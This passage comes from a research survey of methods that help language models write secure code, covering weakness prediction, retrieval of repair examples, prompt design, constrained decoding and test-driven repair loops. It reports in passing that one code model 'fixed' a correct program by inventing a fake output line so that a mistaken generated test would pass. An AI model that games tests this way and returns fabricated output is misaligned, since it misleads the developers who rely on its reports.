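Neither score measures false alarms. Every task in CWEval has a weakness by design, so flagging a weakness in every task doesn't lower a selector's score. In everyday programming, where many functions carry no particular risk, the same selector could fill prompts with irrelevant warnings.

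### Near misses and wrong defences

Some predictions that don't match the benchmark's label are more precise than the label. The CWE-943 task is probably an example. Its Go version, at least, uses SQLite, an SQL database, so "SQL injection" describes the danger more precisely than the official label.

SecGent's misses include similar cases. It didn't find the labelled entry for 13 tasks, but Al Mamun and Uddin judged that for four of them it had retrieved another weakness relevant to the security tests. Three of the 13 were versions of an encryption task labelled CWE-327, for the use of a weak algorithm. The tests for that task also check that the program picks a random starting value for each encryption, and SecGent had retrieved CWE-329, which is about predictable starting values.

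Another task, about redirects within a single website, has the broad label CWE-20. For the C++ version, SecGent's five records included partial string comparison (CWE-187), the mistake a program makes if it accepts `example.com.attacker.com` because the address contains `example.com`.

Other near misses are more harmful, because two weaknesses can look alike but need different defences. Xu and colleagues give the example of a selector that confuses server-side request forgery (SSRF) with an open redirect. In both, the program places too much trust in a web address supplied by a user.

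With an open redirect, the website sends a visitor's browser to an address the attacker chose, perhaps a fake login page. A common remedy is to show a page warning visitors that they are leaving the site. With SSRF, the server itself fetches the address, so an attacker can use it to reach machines inside the company's network that aren't open to the public. A warning page doesn't help, because no person sees it. The program has to check which machine it is about to contact and refuse internal addresses, including when an outside address redirects to one.

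Even closely related weaknesses can need separate defences. Wang and colleagues' secure solution to the directory task prevents command injection in the standard way, by passing the path to `ls` as a separate argument. But `ls` still treats any argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, so if a directory were named `-a`, the function would list the current directory instead. This weakness is argument injection (CWE-88), which has the same parent in the catalogue as command injection.

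The distance between the predicted weakness and the real one in the catalogue is therefore only a rough guide to whether the prediction will help. It matters more whether the defence against the predicted weakness would also stop the real one.

### Retrieving examples of repaired code

The selectors described so far all produce text about weaknesses. Two earlier systems, CodeGuarder and RESCUE, search collections of real vulnerabilities and also give the code model examples of repaired code. An example can show exactly which function to call, but a collection covers only weaknesses that someone has gathered examples of.

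Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, designed CodeGuarder for coding tools that already look up sample code, even when an attacker has planted insecure samples. They started from 12,053 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. For each pair, a language model described what the code was for, why it was vulnerable and how the repair worked.

CodeGuarder indexes each flaw by what the code containing it was meant to do, and its search compares the user's request with those descriptions. SecGent addresses the vocabulary problem from the opposite direction, by turning the task into a description of a flaw.

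CodeGuarder also splits the request into subtasks and searches for each one separately, because one function can have several flaws. A request to copy a string, for example, involves reserving memory and then copying the text, and either step can cause a buffer overflow.

A long request can produce more advice than a model uses well, so CodeGuarder keeps only the five riskiest subtasks. It calculates the risk of a subtask q as

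W(q) = sum of w(j) over all entries j retrieved for q,

where w(j) is how common that type of flaw was in an earlier study of AI-written code. Null-pointer errors made up 40% of the flaws in that study and buffer overflows 26%, so their entries get weights of about 0.40 and 0.26. Any weakness missing from the study's table gets 0.01.

The search results depend on the task, but a fixed ranking determines which entries to drop. Command injection, SQL injection and cross-site scripting are missing from that ranking, so in a request with more than five subtasks, an entry about null pointers counts 40 times as much as one about command injection. The ranking suits C far better than Python.

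*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) starts its search only after the code model has written a first draft. For the directory task, this would resolve the uncertainty in step 3 of the blueprint. If the draft calls `os.popen`, which runs a shell command, command injection is a real risk. This approach requires at least one extra round of code generation, and the final program may not use the same functions as the draft.

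RESCUE has a collection of 704 vulnerabilities and their repairs. Shi and Zhang had GPT-4o summarise the causes and remedies for each weakness type. They also cut the code samples from about 90 lines to about 17 by removing statements unrelated to the repair.

The search uses two clues to pick up to four weakness types. One is the code model's explanation of what could make the task vulnerable, and the other is the list of library functions that the draft calls. It then looks for the best code sample within those types, using the same two clues plus the similarity between the draft and the sample. To combine the clues, RESCUE adds up a score for each candidate d:

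RRF(d) = sum over clues i of V_i(d) / (r_i(d) + 60).

Here r_i(d) is the candidate's rank according to clue i. V_i(d) is 1 if the candidate is in that clue's top ten and its match is strong enough, and 0 otherwise. A candidate ranked first on one clue that doesn't qualify on the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A candidate ranked tenth on both clues scores 2/70, or about 0.029, so it ranks higher overall. The formula favours weaknesses that both clues support. If nothing matches strongly enough, RESCUE adds no advice, so it can leave harmless tasks without any.

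Shi and Zhang used CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 94 security-sensitive tasks, to test which clues matter by comparing the joint success of the finished programs. This measures retrieval indirectly, but only the clues varied.

| Clues used in the search | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code only | 57.1% | 51.1% | 61.7% |
| Function calls only | 61.4% | 52.1% | 62.2% |
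| Explanation of the cause only | 63.2% | 53.6% | 66.2% |
| All three | 65.6% | 56.2% | 64.8% |

Similar code was the weakest clue for all three models, and the explanation of the cause was the strongest single one. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the explanation worked better alone than in combination with other clues. This fits the results from SecGent, where a guess about what could go wrong made a good search query.

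RESCUE's small collection of examples is a bigger limitation. RESCUE has no examples for 15 of the weakness types in CodeGuard+'s Python tasks and 7 of those in its C and C++ tasks. It also has no Java examples, so when Xu and colleagues ran it on Java tasks, the code model received only the original prompt.

In *SEEK*, Gadey, Tohn and colleagues (2026) criticise both systems. They object to CodeGuarder's search because code with the same purpose can have an unrelated flaw, which is a fair point. They also argue that RESCUE's draft helps only if the model can already write secure code. That seems too strong, because an insecure draft still shows which functions the program is likely to call.

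Their own system, SEEK, combines prediction with search. A planner model names the likely CWE entries, as in BRACE. For each entry, it writes a probable cause and a short piece of insecure code, much as SecGent does. SEEK then searches only the repairs filed under that entry and its direct children. If it finds none, it tries the grandchildren. It never moves up to the parent, since a broader entry would bring in less relevant examples.

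A second model can reject the planner's prediction once and suggest a better one, and it can discard examples that don't fit. If nothing suitable is left, the code model gets the task without advice.

With Gemma 4 31B writing the code, joint success on CodeGuard+ was 77.5%, compared with 73.4% when SEEK searched its whole collection without narrowing it by CWE entry. Naming the weakness first therefore appears to help, even when the aim is to find an example. But narrowing the search also makes a wrong prediction more harmful, because it may exclude the right examples. The second model is meant to catch such mistakes, but SEEK uses Gemma 4 31B for both planning and checking, so the checker may well miss a weakness that the planner missed.

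## Instructing the code model about the chosen weaknesses

Once a selector has named the likely weaknesses, the code model needs information about them. BRACE gives it MITRE's name, description and advice for each weakness, then instructs it to return complete code, meet the functional requirements and apply the listed defences.

Xu and colleagues varied this text in experiments on CyberNative, a public set of programming requests that tend to produce insecure code. They tested four small open-weight models on 142 tasks in each of three languages (C++, Java and Python), for 12 combinations of model and language. A language model trained as a grader labelled each program safe or unsafe. The safe code rate, the share of programs labelled safe, depends on the grader's accuracy and doesn't measure whether the programs work.

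### Relevant, random and mistaken warnings

With the selector's choices in the prompt, the average safe code rate was 91.2%. When Xu and colleagues replaced those choices with the same number of random entries from the same catalogue, in the same format, the rate fell in all 12 combinations, to an average of 44.2%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing the right weaknesses.

The largest single gap was in C++, where many of the tasks involve memory. Qwen3 14B wrote safe C++ code 97.9% of the time with relevant warnings, but only 16.2% with random ones and 15.5% with a generic security prompt. *Broken by Default* (2026) also found that general advice does little to prevent memory flaws. A prompt asking for best practices and protection against integer overflow lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and flaws in memory allocation hardly changed.

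Random warnings led to safer code than the generic prompt in 10 of the 12 combinations, perhaps because some of the warnings happened to fit the task. The generic prompt averaged 33.9%. The random warnings may still have broken some programs, which this measure wouldn't detect.

Random entries are also easy to ignore because most are unrelated to the task. A selector's real mistakes are more plausible. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such mistakes by having eight models write their own warnings. Each model listed five weaknesses that might arise in a Python task, then wrote the code with that list in its prompt. CodeQL checked whether the code contained the weakness the task was designed to provoke.

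Testing eight models on two benchmarks gave 16 comparisons with a plain prompt. On tasks where the model's list included the right weakness, that weakness became less common in 14 of the 16 comparisons. On tasks where the list missed it, it became more common in 10. The worst case was GPT-3.5 Turbo on the SecurityEval benchmark, where its list missed the right weakness in 70 tasks. The share of its programs with that weakness rose from 4.3% to 22.9% on those tasks, possibly because the list directed the model toward other weaknesses. GPT-4o's code improved on both benchmarks even when its list was wrong, so a bad list may do less harm to stronger models.

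### How many weaknesses to name

More entries make it more likely that the prompt includes the right one. Xu and colleagues tried up to 100 entries in C++ and Java. The safe code rate rose steeply at first, peaked at three to five entries and then declined, more gently in Java than in C++. With 100 entries, the C++ rate was below 40%, and generating the code took about five times as long as with none.

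Xu and colleagues think the useful advice gets lost among the rest. But any selector runs out of relevant weaknesses well before 100, so the later entries are also less relevant. The experiment can't separate the effect of a long prompt from that of irrelevant advice, but either would be a reason for a team to limit the list to about five weaknesses.

Most of the improvement in safe code comes from the first entry. When the prompt gave only the numbers and names of the weaknesses, the average safe code rate was 83.0% with one entry, 86.8% with two and 88.0% with three.

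### How much to say about each one

That 88.0% is close to the 91.2% for the full text, which suggests that descriptions and advice add little overall. However, each model's averages across the three languages show that the effect depends on the model.

| Code model | Generic security prompt | Random weaknesses, full text | Selected weaknesses, names only | Selected weaknesses, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
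| Qwen3 8B | 31.5% | 40.4% | 80.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.3% | 43.9% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.5% | 31.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.2% | 61.5% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The two larger models needed little more than the weaknesses' names. Qwen3 8B gained almost 14 points from the full text. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, gained from it in Java and Python, but its rate in C++ fell from 86.6% to 57.0%. BRACE's text also lowered this model's score by 4.9 points on HumanEval, a set of ordinary Python tasks, while the average for all four models barely changed. A team using a very small model should therefore test the short version first.

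An explanation written for the task seems to help a little more than the weakness's name alone. In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the models only the right weakness, either as a number and name or as an explanation of how it could arise in that task. For a task that involved computing a Fibonacci number with a loop, the short version was CWE-835, a loop that never reaches its exit condition. For the longer version, GPT-4o wrote that a mistake in updating the loop counter or the variables that hold the sequence could keep the loop running forever.

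On SecurityEval, an average of 20.7% of programs had the target weakness with a plain prompt, 15.3% when the prompt included the weakness's name, and 13.6% when it included the explanation. The explanation did at least as well as the name for every model on both benchmarks. This suggests that BRACE would work better if it kept the selector's short reason.

But a weak selector's own description of a weakness can be misleading. GPT-4o rated 98.6% of its own descriptions of the target weakness as matching the official definition, but only 46.5% of CodeLlama 7B's. A reasonable compromise is to use MITRE's name and defence, and add one sentence from a strong selector about where the danger is.

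### Do the models already know the defence?

Xu and colleagues take the results from prompts that name weaknesses without giving remedies as evidence that code models have dormant security knowledge. This seems largely right about knowledge of defences. Qwen3 14B wrote safe C++ 97.2% of the time when the prompt named three weaknesses but gave no remedies, so it must have learned the remedies in training. In a separate test of six commercial models, a generic security prompt that named no weaknesses raised the average safe code rate from 21.8% to 84.3%.

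Part of that rise may have a simpler explanation, because some CyberNative requests ask for unsafe code. One tells the model to copy a long string into a ten-character buffer with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits. A model that does so may be able to identify the danger and still follow the instruction. In that case, a security prompt works mainly by allowing the model to depart from the request. With BRACE, the model shortened the string and used a copying function with a size limit, which is safe but isn't quite the program the user described.

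It is more doubtful that the models know what can go wrong. BRACE's selector was Gemma 4 31B, which is larger than any of the four code models in the table, so the code models may have benefited from a judgement they couldn't have made themselves.

Xu and colleagues tested this by having each code model audit its own work. The model first wrote a draft from the task alone. It then described the suspected weakness, the defence needed and the behaviour to preserve. In a fresh session, it received the task, the draft and these notes, and wrote a final version. The average safe code rate was 54.9%, higher than the 33.9% for a generic prompt but far below BRACE's 91.2%. In Python, Qwen3 8B reached only 19.0%, compared with 28.2% for the generic prompt. The audit beat BRACE in one combination of model and language, Gemma 3 4B in C++, where BRACE's full text had done badly.

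The small models therefore seem able to write many defences but not to identify reliably when they are needed. A strong model can do both at least some of the time. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, when GPT-4o wrote its own list of five weaknesses, the share of its programs with the target weakness fell from 15.0% to 2.6% on the larger benchmark, SecCodePLT.

The audit result does not establish that a warning works better before the code is written than afterwards, because BRACE also used a larger model to find the weaknesses and gave the code model MITRE's text. A fair test of timing would compare giving the code model the same diagnosis before and after the first draft. Warning the model in advance can produce safe code in one attempt, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss weaknesses that arise only from how the model implements the program.

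### Defences that break the program

A model can follow a relevant warning and still write a useless program, as the pattern for language tags in the header task showed. The directory-listing program in Al Mamun and Uddin's comparison is a clearer case because it rejected absolute paths, which are no more likely than relative paths to cause command injection.

The prompt for that task came from BootstrapFewShot, an automatic method that collects successful programs and shows them to the model as worked examples. The examples in the prompt were all in C, although the task was in Python. This mismatch may have contributed to the mistake, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

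Another tuned prompt, made for Qwen3-Coder-30B, gave detailed advice for Python, C and JavaScript but none for Go. On the nine Go tasks, joint success was 79.4% lower than with the plain prompt, so advice for one language can apparently harm results in another.

SecGent can fail in a similar way when its search returns the wrong weakness. One JavaScript task concerns the unsafe loading of stored data (CWE-502), but the retrieved text included warnings about path traversal. With a plain prompt, 15 of 20 programs worked, compared with only 4 with SecGent. Al Mamun and Uddin point out that other parts of the system also differed, so the mistaken warnings may not explain the whole drop.

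Showing the model examples of repaired code seems more likely to break its programs than giving it descriptions of weaknesses. Across four open-weight models, 73.0% of programs worked with a plain prompt, 69.5% with five CWE descriptions found by a simple search, and 60.1% with CodeGuarder's explanations and code examples. The two methods also chose their material differently, so the form of the advice may explain only part of the gap between them.

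### Wording the instruction

To preserve the program's normal behaviour, SecGent prompts the code model to keep the required function signature, the results for valid input and any side effects. The prompt also presents the weaknesses as possible concerns, not as reasons to change what the task requires.

The programs SecGent produced before any repairs give some idea of how well this works. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, 75.6% of them worked, compared with 76.5% for a plain prompt, whereas the simple search had lowered the share by 11 points. Better retrieval probably explains some of this difference. Presenting the entries as possible weaknesses can't explain all of it, because the simple search did that too.

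A team without a separate selector can combine the steps in one prompt. *SecPI* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to identify possible CWE entries, write working code, and then make sure that none of those weaknesses remain and the code still works.

For the directory task, an instruction based on these findings might read:

> The function may be vulnerable to OS command injection (CWE-78) if it passes the path to a shell. Use a library function or pass the path as a separate argument. Every valid path in the specification must still work, including absolute paths. Do not add restrictions that are not in the specification. Keep the required signature, return values and errors.

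This instruction identifies one weakness, where it could arise and one defence against it. The rest of the instruction protects the function's normal behaviour. The example of absolute paths is useful because it comes from the task description and rules out a known mistake. None of these experiments tested this exact wording.

*SecureForge* (2026) added information about the weakness being tested to a prompt that already asked for secure code. The expanded prompt reduced weaknesses less than the prompts that SecureForge's optimisation process produced.

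### Applying one practice at a time

Spreading the advice over many steps also avoids an overloaded prompt. *Fortifying LLM-Based Code Generation with Graph-Based Reasoning on Secure Coding Practices* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes GRASP, which does this with 28 practices from a checklist by the security non-profit OWASP. The practices form a graph in which arrows lead from general practices to specific ones, and from prerequisites to the practices that depend on them. For example, input validation comes before handling validation errors.

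GRASP starts with code that the model wrote without security advice, then works through the graph. For each practice GRASP reaches, the model rates the practice's relevance from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3, the model revises the code and GRASP continues to the practices that follow from that one. GRASP skips a practice, without having the model rate it, if none of the practices leading to it were relevant. At the end, the model reviews the code against the original task.

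One of Patir and colleagues' examples is a Python function that unpacks an archive into `/tmp/unpack`. If the archive contains a file with a name such as `../../settings`, the function could write it outside that folder. The model rated memory management 1 and made no change for it, because Python manages memory itself. It rated path validation 5 and added a check that every file stays inside the folder.

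It also gave a practice about overwriting files a rating of 4, and made the function stop if a file already exists. The task didn't ask for this, and it causes an error when the same archive is unpacked twice. So a step-by-step method can also over-restrict a program.

The share of valid programs in which CodeQL found no flaw rose from about 60% to at least 80% for all four models. But the share that were both secure and working on the first attempt rose only for GPT-4o-mini, from 47% to 58%, and fell slightly for the other three. Patir and colleagues traced many of the failures to outdated or unstable security libraries that the model had added.

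They nevertheless conclude that GRASP maintains functional correctness, mainly because results improve with more attempts. With ten attempts, GPT-4o-mini had an 84% chance of producing at least one program that was secure and worked. A developer benefits from this only if their tests are good enough to identify that program.

GRASP's relevance ratings mattered less than its step-by-step method. When the models applied every practice in turn, whatever its relevance, 74% to 80% of programs were secure, compared with 75% to 82% for the full system. When they received all the practices at once as a list, only 56% to 70% were secure. A model that considers one irrelevant practice at a time can easily leave the code unchanged, whereas the practices in a long list compete for its attention. This could explain why relevance was decisive in BRACE's results but mattered less here. The step-by-step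 versions also gave the models many more chances to revise the code.

Those revisions take time. GRASP used about 22 steps per task, which cost roughly one cent with GPT-4o-mini. BRACE needs two calls, one to the selector and one to the code model.

### Forcing phrases into the code

A code model may not follow the instructions in its prompt. Constrained decoding enforces requirements by controlling which words the model can produce. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker et al., 2024) applied it to the 91 tasks of the original CodeGuard+ benchmark, with a list for each task of phrases that the code had to contain or avoid. For example, code that prints text into a buffer might have to use `snprintf`, which limits the length, and code that reads from an array might have to check that the index is within bounds.

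In ordinary generation, a model picks each piece of a program y according to its probability given the prompt x. Constrained decoding adds a condition:

y ~ P(y | x), such that y satisfies every constraint in Φ,

where Φ is the set of phrases required or banned for that task. The program keeps several partial versions of the code at once. At each step, it extends them with likely continuations that avoid the banned phrases, and also tries inserting the next part of a required phrase. It then keeps likely versions at different stages of completing the required phrases, so that it doesn't force them in too early or forget them.

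Joint success rose for all seven open models. With CodeLlama 34B, it rose from 49.0% to 60.9%, although the share of working programs fell from 81.7% to 69.8%. Even StarCoder2 3B, a much smaller model, reached 59.6%, compared with 47.5% for GPT-4 without constraints. But Fu and colleagues wrote the constraints with each task's likely weakness in mind, and GPT-4 received no such help, so the comparison mostly shows how much the right hint helps.

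Required phrases are also a crude definition of security because they can't specify order. A check for a missing value protects the program only if it comes before the program uses that value. The decoder also can't reject unfinished code just because it looks unsafe. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) explains that a partial program that hasn't yet cleaned the user's input may still do so later. One proposal is to generate the whole program at once and adjust it until it meets the constraints. Fu and colleagues tried this with StarCoder2 3B, but only 46.1% of the programs worked, partly because the method confused similar punctuation marks such as `[` and `(`.

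A later study, *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), found that the software returns no code if the required phrases are missing, which makes it unsuitable for new tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that a re-evaluation found small or negative security gains with Mistral, another open model.

More recent decoding methods replace the handwritten phrases with a trained component, such as a small security model that adjusts the probability of each word. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) notes that this component adds computation every time the model generates code. These methods also require control over how each word is selected, which users of most commercial models don't have.

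## Testing for the predicted weaknesses and repairing the code

A code model can fail to follow a warning in its prompt, or follow it badly. The most direct way to find out is to attack the finished program. SecGent and SecAwareCoder therefore also use their predictions to write tests, and return any failures to the code model for repair.

### From a predicted weakness to a test

A security test needs an input that an attacker could supply, a call to the operation at risk, and a sign of harm that the test can detect. MITRE's *CWE-117*, the catalogue entry for log injection, has an example with all three. A Java program expects a number from the user and writes any other input to its log with an error message. The attacker enters "twenty-one", then line breaks, then `INFO: User logged out=badguy`. The log now contains a separate entry about a logout that never happened. A test can submit the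 same text and check whether the log has gained an extra line.

SecGent's log-injection test checks for the harmful effect itself, a line break in the finished log entry, whereas SecAwareCoder's security tests usually require the program to reject the attack by raising an exception. For the arithmetic evaluator that Wang and colleagues describe, the test entered `2a+3` and required a `ValueError`. A logging function that replaced line breaks with spaces would be safe but would fail a test that required an exception.

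SecGent tests for only one of the five weaknesses it retrieves for each task, the one whose attack and effect fit the task most directly. The other four appear in the code model's instructions, but SecGent does not test for them.

### SecGent's log-injection task

Al Mamun and Uddin follow their log-injection task, the C function that formats a user's message for a log, from start to finish. Before any code exists, a language model acting as the tester receives the task description, details of how to call the function, and the five retrieved weaknesses, which include log injection. It writes two test functions in Python. In simplified form, they might look like this:

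```python
def test_functional():
    result = invoke("Hello, World!")
    assert "Hello, World!" in result.value

def test_security():
    result = invoke("Hello\nINFO: forged entry\t")
    assert "\n" not in result.value
    assert "\t" not in result.value
```

Here `invoke` is a helper that runs the function, whatever language it is in, and returns its result, any error messages and whether it crashed. SecGent checks that the Python is valid, that there is exactly one test of each kind, and that the security test belongs to one of the retrieved weaknesses. If a check fails, the tester gets a second attempt. These checks cover the form of the tests, not whether the expected results are right.

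The code model then writes the function without seeing the tests. Its first version formats the message with `snprintf` without checking the message's contents. SecGent compiles this version and runs it in an isolated container. "Hello, World!" comes out correctly, but the line break and the tab remain in the output. The score is (1,0), where the first number is 1 if the functional test passes and the second is 1 if the security test passes.

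Next, the code model receives its own code, the score and the error output from the failed check, and is told to fix the failure while preserving what already works. It changes the function to copy the message into a second buffer, replacing line breaks and tabs with spaces. SecGent runs both tests again, the score rises to (1,1), and the new version replaces the old one.

### Why the tests come before the code

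A tester that reads the code first may take the code's mistakes for intended behaviour. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted faults in 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code.

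Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the new tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would reject a correct fix. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and exposed the fault. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the new test required that error.

The procedure encouraged this result because, like many test-writing tools, it had the model revise each test until the test passed on the code it was given. But the effect doesn't depend entirely on such revision. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that saw buggy code wrote far fewer tests that exposed the bug than models that saw the correct version. Those bugs were general programming faults, but a missing security check should be at least as easy to mistake for intended behaviour, because the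 program works normally without it.

SecGent avoids the problem by never showing the tester any code. It also uses the same pair of tests for all five programs it generates for a task and for every repair. If the tests could change during repair, the system could pass them by weakening a test instead of fixing the program.

Freezing the tests has a drawback. When a new test fails, a developer normally checks whether the test or the code is wrong. SecGent abandons tests that can't run, but if a test runs and fails, SecGent treats the code as the problem, even if the test is wrong.

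### When SecGent keeps a repair

Let f(y) be 1 if program y passes the functional test and 0 if it fails, and let s(y) be the same for the security test. A repaired program y′ replaces y only if

f(y′) ≥ f(y) and s(y′) ≥ s(y), and either f(y′) > f(y) or s(y′) > s(y).

In other words, the repair must improve one result and worsen neither, which economists call a Pareto improvement. The rule allows the following changes.

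| Current score | Scores SecGent accepts | Scores SecGent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (0,0) |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) |
| (0,1) | (1,1) | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |

Repairs stop at (1,1), when the program passes both the functional test and the security test. The rule blocks changes from (1,0) to (0,1), in which a program becomes safe because it no longer works. Security advice often produces such changes. A program that fails to compile scores (0,0), so any repair that passes either test is an improvement.

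The scores are coarse because each test function either passes or fails as a whole. If a security test makes four checks and a repair gets the code to pass only three of them, the score doesn't change and SecGent discards the repair. The code model gets at most two attempts per program, so discarding a partial repair could matter.

### What the repairs changed

Al Mamun and Uddin ran this loop on five programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, or 595 programs per model. They used CWEval's hidden tests to compare each program before and after repair. In the table, a gain is a program that became both working and secure, and a loss is a program that was both before repair but not after.

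| Code model | Programs sent for repair | Programs with a kept repair | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 270 | 45 | 30 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 259 | 130 | 13 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 385 | 34 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 305 | 30 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 73 | 52 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 1,292 | 291 | 71 | 11 |

SecGent kept the original code for most of the programs sent for repair. Of the 291 programs it changed, 209 had the same joint result as before, so a better score on the generated tests usually did not change this more important measure.

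Joint success rose from 72.3% to 77.1% for Gemma 4 and from 89.4% to 92.1% for Sonnet 5.5, but only from 65.0% to 66.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The other two models also gained little, about a percentage point or less. Sonnet's result is encouraging because its code had the least room for improvement and needed the fewest repairs.

The loop mostly gets broken programs working. Of the 71 gains, 66 began with a program that didn't work, and in 65 cases a compilation failure or a failed functional test triggered the repair. On the hidden security tests, 58 programs improved, but 48 of them started working at the same time, including 30 that had failed to compile. Only 10 became secure without working any better.

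In a typical case, Gemma 4 wrote a redirect function that was supposed to accept addresses within `example.com`, including subdomains such as `music.example.com`. The code took the text after the last dot, which is only `com`, and compared it with the whole domain, so it rejected every subdomain. After a functional test caught the mistake, the code model changed the comparison to cover the full domain name and the dot before it. The security test confirmed that the function still rejected `example.com.attacker.com`.

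One reason is that the code model had already received security advice. Before any repairs, 76.1% of Gemma 4's programs worked and 72.3% worked and were secure, so fewer than 4% worked but were insecure. Almost a quarter didn't work, so there was far more for the functional tests to find than for the security tests.

This explanation fits Qwen3-Coder-30B less well. More than a tenth of its programs worked but were insecure before the repairs, and the share was about the same afterwards. The security tests may have missed those flaws, or the model may have been unable to fix them. The published totals don't separate these two causes.

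### Repairs that satisfy a mistaken test

The 11 losses are under 4% of the programs with kept repairs, but 13% of the 82 cases in which a repair changed the joint result. For GPT-OSS-20B, 7 of the 20 such cases were losses.

The clearest example is a Python version of the directory-listing task, which asks for the output of `ls -l`. Gemma 4's first program ran the command safely, returned the result, and passed both of CWEval's hidden tests. But the generated functional test required the directory's own name to appear in the output, and `ls -l` lists only a directory's contents. The code model's repair checked for the name and, if it was missing, added a made-up line in the format of a real entry. Both generated tests then passed, so SecGent replaced a correct program with one that returned false information.

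Mistaken security tests can be worse because they may reward the flaw. One such test expected ten bytes from a five-byte buffer, so a program could pass only by going past the buffer's end. Al Mamun and Uddin attribute five of the losses to security tests that rewarded unsafe behaviour and three to functional tests with wrong expectations. In two more, the header functions began to refuse spaces because the functional test tried only `en-US`, which has no space.

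The remaining loss came from the test environment, where a Go program that Sonnet 5.5 had written wouldn't compile. The model repaired the program by removing the import of a database driver, and it then failed both hidden tests.

All seven of GPT-OSS-20B's losses began with a program that passed CWEval's tests but failed a generated security test. Four came from the Python version of the log-injection task, so SecGent generated harmful tests there even for the weakness it handled well in C. The retention rule can't prevent these losses, because it measures improvement only against the generated tests.

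### Checking tests on vulnerable and secure programs

One way to catch a bad test before using it is to run it on two programs, one with the weakness and one without. Charoosaei and colleagues classify tests by running them on faulty and corrected code, and their categories also work for security tests.

| Vulnerable program | Secure program | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Detects the weakness |
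| Passes | Fails | Rewards the weakness |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the weakness |
| Fails | Fails | Expects something wrong |

The test that required ten bytes from a five-byte buffer would probably be in the second row. A functional test should pass on both programs if both perform the task. The directory test would fail on both, since `ls -l` produces the same output however a program runs it.

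In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) applied this check to tests they prepared for 22 Python tasks. The secure program had to pass every test. The vulnerable program had to work normally but fail at least one security test, and each program had to give the same results in three separate runs. Language models then reviewed the tests, followed by three doctoral students.

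That is a lot of work for 22 tasks, and a system that receives a new request has no secure program to start from. It could have a model write both programs, but the model might misinterpret the task the same way each time. Running the programs would still catch some of these errors. For example, a program may rely on `ls -l` printing the directory's name, and running it would show that the command doesn't.

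Other shortcuts work only for established code. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) drops any new test that doesn't pass twice on the unmodified program. This is sensible when the existing program is right, but for newly generated code it would bring back the problem of tests that protect faults.

*HardSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for hardware design code, dropped 246 of its 1,170 draft tasks for failing quality checks. Even after this screening, its remaining tests detected an average of only 70.2% of deliberately altered programs.

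Comparing one vulnerable and one secure program also wouldn't have exposed the flaw in the header test, because both programs could accept `en-US`. Adding a third program that was secure but too strict might have helped, since a good functional test should fail it. A simpler precaution is to test every valid example in the task description. Al Mamun and Uddin recommend the two-program check and a wider range of valid inputs as future work, so we don't yet know how many of the 11 losses these would prevent.

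### Repair with checked tests

Liang and colleagues' main experiment gives some idea of what repair can achieve with better tests. Their system, SecTDD, uses tests prepared in advance rather than predicting weaknesses or writing tests during the task. The repair loop can see some of the tests but not others, and it is allowed two revisions. The hidden tests cover different forms of attack, so a program can't pass them just by handling the visible inputs.

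The researchers started each feedback method from the same 465 programs, so any difference in results comes from the repairs. In 252 cases, a visible test failed and the code model revised the program. Structured feedback, which gave the model at most two failures at a time with security failures first, turned 80 unsuccessful programs into working and secure ones without breaking any that had already succeeded. Sending all the raw error logs fixed 83 programs and broke 3. Each method did better than the other on 6 programs and they tied on 453, so structuring the feedback made little difference.

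Many of these repairs fixed security alone. On nine Python tasks from CWEval, 38 of the 44 structured-feedback repairs started with a program that worked but was insecure. Better tests may have contributed, but so did the starting code, which the models had written without any security advice, leaving more flaws for the loop to fix.

SecTDD also tested the effect of showing the code model the tests before it starts, which SecGent doesn't allow. Showing all the visible tests raised hidden joint success by an average of 19.3 percentage points, although the rate fell in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Hiding reliable tests may therefore withhold useful information. Hiding tests makes more sense in SecGent, because a code model that saw a mistaken test could build the mistake into its first version.

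A repair loop can't respond to a flaw that its tests miss. All 55 programs in one set from DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the visible tests, so the loop made no revisions. Five of them failed the hidden tests, and more rounds of repair wouldn't have changed that.

### SecAwareCoder's paired tests

SecAwareCoder also writes functional and security tests, but bases them on its vulnerability hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis about path traversal becomes a test that supplies `../../etc/passwd` and checks that the program refuses it. When a test fails, the repairing model is told whether the input was ordinary or hostile, and it traces the failure to a hypothesis and the proposed defence. This should make the repair more precise than an error message alone would.

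The loop stops when every generated test passes or after two repairs. Wang and colleagues don't describe an equivalent of SecGent's retention rule, so the second repair could undo a fix from the first.

An ablation on CodeSecEval removed the tests and the repairs together to measure what this part of the system contributes. Pass@1 in the table is joint success on the hidden tests.

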